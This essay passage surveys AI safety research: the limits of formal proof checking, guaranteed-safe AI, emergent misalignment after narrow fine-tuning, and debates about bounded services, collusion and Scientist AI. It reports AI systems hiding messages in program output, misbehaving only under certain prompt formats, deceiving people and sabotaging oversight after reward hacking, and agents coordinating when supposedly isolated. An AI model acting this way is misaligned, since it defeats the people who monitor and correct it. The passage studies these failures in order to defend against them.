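The formal statement is the hardest part to trust, since no program can compare it with what people meant.

The kernel also checks only the finished proof, not what a capable core might do while searching for it. Yudkowsky gave this second problem as his reason for doubting that he could build a proof-finder safely.

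### What a specification leaves open

Lean can check programs as well as theorems. Suppose a company asks an untrusted model for a program that sorts lists and a proof that it meets a written specification. Each program in the table meets its specification.

| Specification | A program that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Returns an empty list every time |
| The output is a rearrangement of the input in ascending order | Tries every possible order until it finds the right one |
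| The same, within a reasonable number of steps | Sorts quickly, but hides a message in the order of equal items |

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rules this out. For a list of plain numbers, it also leaves only one possible output, so 3, 1, 2 must become 1, 2, 3. But the specification still doesn't limit running time. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, so a program that tries them at a billion per second could take 77 years.

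The last program matters when the items are more than numbers. If a hospital sorts patient records by age, the records of ten patients of the same age can appear in about 3.6 million orders, enough to encode any six-digit number. Also requiring equal items to keep their original order would prevent this.

A checker makes the core's aim irrelevant to anything the specification covers, but the aim can still influence whatever the specification leaves open. Loose instructions usually work between people because colleagues try to do what was meant. Users can't count on an untrusted core to do the same, so they have to anticipate gaps in the specification.

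### Wrongly formalized theorems

Mathematicians have the same difficulty when they translate a theorem into Lean. In ordinary mathematics, 5 is the only natural number n for which n − 5 = 0. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is also 0 and the literal translation is false. The opposite error, accidentally writing two assumptions that can't both hold, is worse because any conclusion follows from them and the kernel will accept a trivial proof of it.

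Translation errors have occurred in miniF2F, a set of formalized contest problems that OpenAI published and researchers use to compare automated provers. Reservoir, the registry of Lean packages, lists a later version from Google DeepMind that includes "corrections to formalizations". A prover tested on the uncorrected statements may get credit for proving something easier than the contest problem, or lose credit for failing to prove something false. Bad translations were still good practice for AlphaProof, but a proof of a different statement doesn't help someone who wants the answer to a particular question.

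Errors can also arise in translating a written proof into a formal one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that a smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the argument and verify it in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that they don't match.

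The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In a simple first example, Astra received a wrong proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and a request to write the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original was sound.

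One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean proof also give different bounds on the pressure and reach them by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues attribute such mismatches to the model revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, with the written proof only as a guide. If the written proof contains an error, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

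None of this casts doubt on the formal theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But a reader who wants to learn the method from the paper can't rely on Lean to verify the paper's lemmas.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their argument applies to a program that must handle every possible text. Experts can still carefully read one important theorem and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

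### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

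When a result has a Lean proof, a reader has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one OpenAI describes, and the kernel checks the proof. Without one, somebody has to follow the whole argument, and OpenAI warned that such results could contain errors. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI had published in August, each with a Lean proof.

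Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problem, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A kernel would have rejected any formal proof that depended on the wrong sign.

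The difference between the two groups grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 350, and writes a convincing but flawed proof for 5% of the rest. That produces about 180 flawed proofs, so about a third of the convincing ones are wrong. Lean would reject every flawed proof, while human reviewers would miss most of them because they are convincing. The real proportion is probably lower. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, though he worries about the ones without Lean proofs.

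Formal proofs don't show whether a result is valuable. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area of number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

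Later that month, OpenAI said that its model had also proved that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check it yet.

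### Guarantees about the physical world

Proofs and sorting programs are unusual because people can define success exactly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend the method to AI systems that act in the world. Their approach needs three things:

- **A world model**, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
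- **A safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of the world model.
- **A verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The core can remain completely opaque, because the guarantee depends on these three things and not on the core's aim. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't provide this guarantee, because a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple was then at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder whose Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build tools for this approach.

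Suppose a delivery robot moves along a hospital corridor at up to 1 metre a second. The world model allows people to move in any direction at up to 3 metres a second, and the specification forbids the robot to be moving when it touches someone. The robot can stop from top speed in half a second, during which it travels 0.25 metres and a person can cover 1.5 metres. It therefore meets the specification if its sensors respond instantly and it always brakes as soon as anyone comes within 1.75 metres. This holds whether the program that steers it is a few lines of code or a large neural network.

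Engineers could write this world model by hand, but for transformative work, such as running a large research programme, it would have to cover laboratories, companies and people's decisions, which nobody can write down. The learned core that the method was meant to make harmless might therefore have to supply the world model as well. Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this. They expect that very complex settings will need world models produced by machine learning, and they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

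They suggest leaving human behaviour open instead of predicting it. The world model lists everything a person might do, and the verifier has to show the system is safe in every case, as in the corridor. This works well when the worst people can do is tolerable, but badly for a system that gives advice or proposes experiments, because somebody could misuse almost any useful answer, so the verifier would have to reject it.

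A world model can also include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A system that takes one step an hour takes 8,760 steps in a year. For 99% confidence over that year, ε could be no more than about one in 870,000, and someone would need good evidence that it is that small.

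Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This shows that such a model could exist, but perhaps only inside the dangerous system's weights, where people could not read or check it.

Their more promising answer is to have language models write the world model as a program that experts can read and audit. The learned core would then write the world model without being part of it, as Astra did with its Breakout network. But no kernel can check whether a description of the world is true. If one core writes both a plan for a new drug and the model of its effects, it could leave a dangerous interaction with a common medicine out of the model, by mistake or on purpose, and the verifier would still certify the plan. Experiments could expose the omission,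 and so could a world model from a separately trained system, unless it leaves out the same interaction.

The specification raises a similar problem. People can write specifications for particular jobs, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of traffic rules for a self-driving car and a limit on how harmful a newly designed molecule may be. A general ban on harm is much harder to formalize. One option they describe is a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts, but a planner may find cases that the networks misjudge, as with LeCun's learned critic.

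They would reduce the pressure to find such cases by requiring a specification that the system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. This improves on a reward without an upper limit, but a planner can still exploit an error on the way to satisfying the specification, especially when errors make an unsafe plan easier to find than a safe one.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. An engineer can dispute the corridor model's figure of 3 metres a second, but in a network trained on videos of corridors, the equivalent assumption would be somewhere in the weights.

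## Whether bounded parts still carry objectives of their own

Where no formal checker can cover the result, the aims of a system's parts matter again. Suppose engineers have built a generally competent system from bounded parts, and a drug company uses it. One part suggests molecules, another predicts their toxicity, a third designs laboratory tests, and a fourth reviews the results. The engineers could have chosen or built these parts in several ways, and each way lets in unintended aims at a different point.

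### Where an aim could enter

If the company trains a separate narrow network for each job, an unintended aim can enter only through that network's own training. The toxicity predictor might have learned from records in which most toxic molecules were large, and so might rate small ones as safe. This fault resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, although a predictor that takes no actions hardly has an aim. Engineers can check for the fault by testing the predictor on small toxic molecules, where the intended and learned rules give different answers. Because the job is narrow, they have a fair chance of thinking of the right test.

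If one general language model does every job with a different prompt, any aim it has is present in every part, and the reviewer shares the blind spots of the part it reviews. Suppose a reviewer misses a dangerous result 10% of the time. Five independent reviewers would all miss it once in 100,000 cases, but five copies with the same blind spot would all miss it 10% of the time. Engineers could measure the overlap by having another developer's model do the review and counting the objections that the original reviewer didn't raise.

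A learned coordinator, which decides what the other parts do next, can have an aim that those parts cannot detect. If training rewards it for every molecule that passes the toxicity check, it might learn to request the kinds of molecule that the predictor misjudges. No single request would look odd. The company could look for a pattern across thousands of requests, since people can read them, or run laboratory tests that never count toward the coordinator's reward. Having people or fixed code choose the subtasks would remove this risk, but it would limit the system to problems that someone already knows how to divide.

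The company could also tune the whole system on its results, such as the number of drugs that regulators approve, which would adjust every part at once. The test designer might drift toward tests that rarely expose side effects, and the reviewer toward accepting them, without either part having a plan. The aim would belong to the combination, like the careless lending at the bank that closed its cautious branches, so testing one part at a time would miss it. Engineers could check for this by replacing a tuned part with an untuned one that has the same written job and does it well alone. If the system's performance collapses, the tuned parts have come to depend on something that the job description leaves out.

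Because training from scratch is expensive, most specialists would probably be copies of a general model with extra training for one job. Researchers have found that the effects of such training often extend beyond that job.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extra training on about 6,000 Python programming tasks. In each task, the user asks for ordinary code, and the answer contains a security hole without any warning. In one example, reprinted in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user requests a web form where people enter a short biography, a location and a website. After this training, the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

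The researchers had another language model grade each answer, and counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% is the fairer estimate of how often misaligned answers occur.

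In two control experiments, a model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and at first seemed not to when trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to test a security scanner. This suggests that faulty code alone does not cause the misalignment, and that the model picks up something about the character of an assistant that would sabotage its user.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car repair. When a user asked the car-repair model for ten quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The researchers also produced the effect through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's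 own answers instead of showing it examples of bad ones.

These models resemble the specialists that a company might adapt from one general model, and they went wrong in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned too, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced the misaligned behaviour.

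A drug company would not deliberately train its specialists on bad advice, but it might reward them with a score they can cheat. OpenAI's researchers tested a milder version of this by training a model that exploited flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks. The model did not become broadly misaligned, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often.

### Rates in large and small models

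Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, because any extra training can weaken a model's earlier safety training. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. The smallest models hardly changed. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment fell in all four large models it tested.

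Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour rose after training. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. Their score is the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so a model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. A model with 14 billion weights had the highest average, 0.565. Models with 4 billion and 12 billion scored about 0.22, and one with 70 billion scored 0.306.

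The two results conflict less than they appear to. The largest model that Domingues and colleagues tested is well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects. In both studies, training on insecure code caused little misalignment in smaller models, while training on bad advice caused much more. All 12 of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, although some of the test questions were also about people's safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects.

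All these percentages are uncertain. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, graded one set of answers under different settings and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model with 8 billion weights on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% of the time after training on toilet humour. So some of the misalignment that researchers attribute to harmful training data may come from training on anything unusual.

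All these experiments started from a general language model. A network trained only to count cells has learned nothing about crime or deceit, so its training cannot bring out such behaviour. The evidence therefore counts much more against Drexler's later picture, in which general models fill limited roles, than against his original one of separately trained services.

### Misalignment that tests miss

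OpenAI found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Later work weakens the case that a company could repair a faulty specialist this way.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models Betley's eight questions twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

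| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Normal questions | Answer formatted as Python text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Mixing in good data had hidden the problem from the standard test. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code left a similar hidden fault. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The control, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code that users had requested, had seemed aligned but also became misaligned when questions mentioned an educational purpose.

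Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a different flaw in claims of quick repair. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and 40 safe examples seemed to end its misalignment permanently. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

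Schreiber and Goldstein think it is better to prevent the problem. Their models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided it in five of seven cases with little loss in task performance. It did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared while the model was still learning the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while keeping its broad alignment better.

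### Is this an aim?

A model's rate of bad answers doesn't show that it pursues an objective. Gupta and colleagues argue that researchers often infer human-like motives from behaviour that has simpler explanations, such as role-play or a general loss of ability. In the experiment by Domingues and colleagues, the model with the highest misalignment score had also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

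The OpenAI explanation, that training brings out a villainous character the model had learned from its original text, comes closest to describing an aim. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute it in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any extra training, they measured how close the model's internal state for each test question was to its average state for the training questions. The closer a question was, the more malicious the answer after training. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 settings. The pattern did not appear when the model was instead instructed to be evil. Writing the same training content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half.

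If Li and colleagues are right, engineers can partly predict where a specialist will misbehave before they train it, and the misbehavior should lessen as its tasks get further from its training. That would help a company that keeps each specialist strictly in its role, but it would help less with a coordinator, whose work can involve any subject.

### Drexler on bounded tasks and collusion

Drexler argues that a bounded task gives a system no reason to pursue anything beyond it. Many researchers worry that a capable system will seek power, resources and survival because these are useful for almost any goal. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that are large and long-lasting enough. A service that has an hour to translate a contract, and whose score falls with every processor it uses, gains nothing from having a data centre next week. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that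 any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and Drexler points out that this includes small goals with deadlines.

This is a sound argument about what the score rewards, but it leaves the unknown-objective problem open, because a model that translates every contract well earns the same score regardless of what it would do if given a month and a bank account. Drexler answers that strong optimization removes whatever doesn't help with the task. That is plausible for a small network trained hard on one job, but a general model keeps much that its current job doesn't use, and the experiments with insecure code and bad advice brought some of it out.

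Drexler also expects something like power-seeking to appear in a whole system of services even if no single service seeks power. Traits that attract users and money become more common because the services that have them survive and spread. Bounding each service doesn't prevent this, and the tendency would show up only in records of which services grow and why.

His defence against collusion is to make it unrewarding. Several systems with different knowledge and abilities compete to propose solutions, and others compete to find faults in them. A critic that doesn't report a fault gives up its reward, and it can't expect a favour in return because no system keeps a memory of earlier rounds. But like the five reviewers, critics that are copies of one model may all leave a fault unreported.

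So the defence depends on diversity and real separation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated during a test.

Drexler thinks developers can make copies of a model diverse through further training and prompts. The evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues compared the internal direction associated with misalignment across copies of one model. Copies trained on bad medical advice and copies trained on bad financial advice had similar directions (0.77, where 1 means identical), but copies trained on bad medical advice and copies trained on insecure code had unrelated ones (−0.04). Copies adapted with different kinds of data may therefore fail in different ways, while copies adapted with similar data probably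 share faults. Separately developed models are a safer choice for critics, although they have also learned from much of the same text.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts that a very capable system may need a general learned core, but he wants to train that core only to predict and explain, never to act. He and his colleagues call this design Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use the answers in their research, and engineers could use them to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

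Suppose an AI agent proposes to start a new chemical process. A theory with 90% support puts the chance of a serious accident at 0.05%, and a rival theory with 10% support puts it at 5%. Weighted by support, the combined estimate is about 0.5%, so a rule against anything above 0.1% blocks the process. A system that used only the better-supported theory would have allowed it.

In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build such a system. The project was still at the research stage in 2026, so the claim that a highly capable predictor would have no aims remains unconfirmed.

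The misaligned models in the OpenAI results only answered questions, so restricting a model to answering questions does not prevent bad behaviour. But the models became misaligned after training on wrong answers, not right ones, which fits Bengio's hope that a system trained for accuracy will stay honest.

A predictive system could still acquire an aim if its predictions can affect their own accuracy. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors who read the forecast may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Training on such cases would favour forecasts that bring about what they predict. Engineers can reduce the risk by scoring the system only on events its answers could not have influenced, such as past events left out of its training data.

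### Plans from a system that wants nothing

Yudkowsky's side answers that a system good enough at answering planning questions is dangerous whatever it wants, because the danger is in the search for plans. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blog post that paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, applies this to a question-answering system asked for a plan to cure cancer. The post argues that most plans that would work involve acquiring power and resources in ways that hurt people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. Reading the plans before using one doesn't solve the problem, since people may fail to recognise a harmful plan and may have to reject a great many before finding a good one.

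How much this matters depends on the share of harmful plans a checker catches and the share of workable plans that are harmless. Suppose a checker, which could be a Scientist AI, approves every harmless plan and catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful ones. If 1% of 100,000 workable plans are harmless, it approves 1,000 harmless plans and 99 harmful ones, so about 9% of the approved plans are harmful. If only one plan in 10,000 is harmless, it approves 10 harmless plans and about 100 harmful ones, so about 91% are harmful. Nobody knows either share for a task like curing cancer.

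Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the same argument would apply to winning a chess game against a grandmaster, where it clearly fails. He listed harder tasks, from proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a large company and taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should count as one of the dangerous ones. He agreed that a system would do these tasks better if it pursued goals more strongly, but he did not agree that it has to pursue goals that way to do the tasks well.

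One commenter proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Another returned to chess and imagined a system that could recommend anything. It might advise the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, which would let the grandmaster know that the system had found out about an affair. An ordinary chess program can't do this because it searches only legal moves. Likewise, in the drug company, a part that searches only through molecules can propose a harmful molecule, but not a way to mislead the regulator. A coordinator that searches through everything the company could do might propose both.

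### What experiments could settle

Several of these disagreements are empirical. To test Drexler's claim about long-range aims, researchers could train systems on tasks with strict limits on time and resources, then give them a chance to keep resources after the deadline. They should test both adapted general models and networks trained from scratch for one job, because the claim is much more plausible for networks trained from scratch. To test his claim about collusion, they could plant faults that the critics would gain from hiding, and compare copies of one model with models from different developers.

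Researchers need to test whether the harm estimates in Bengio's proposal stay accurate for plans selected by a search. Simulated chemistry would be a good place to start, because researchers can calculate the true result. If the estimates are much worse for selected plans than for random ones, a Scientist AI would be a weaker guardrail than its average accuracy suggests.

The dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky is also about facts, but testing it directly would require building a system that can cure cancer and seeing whether it is dangerous. Researchers can look for a trend in less capable models by measuring whether their ability to manipulate people improves as fast as their ability to do science. Whether a misaligned specialist has an aim or only a bad habit is partly a question of definition, and Gupta and colleagues recommend stating in advance what evidence would count.
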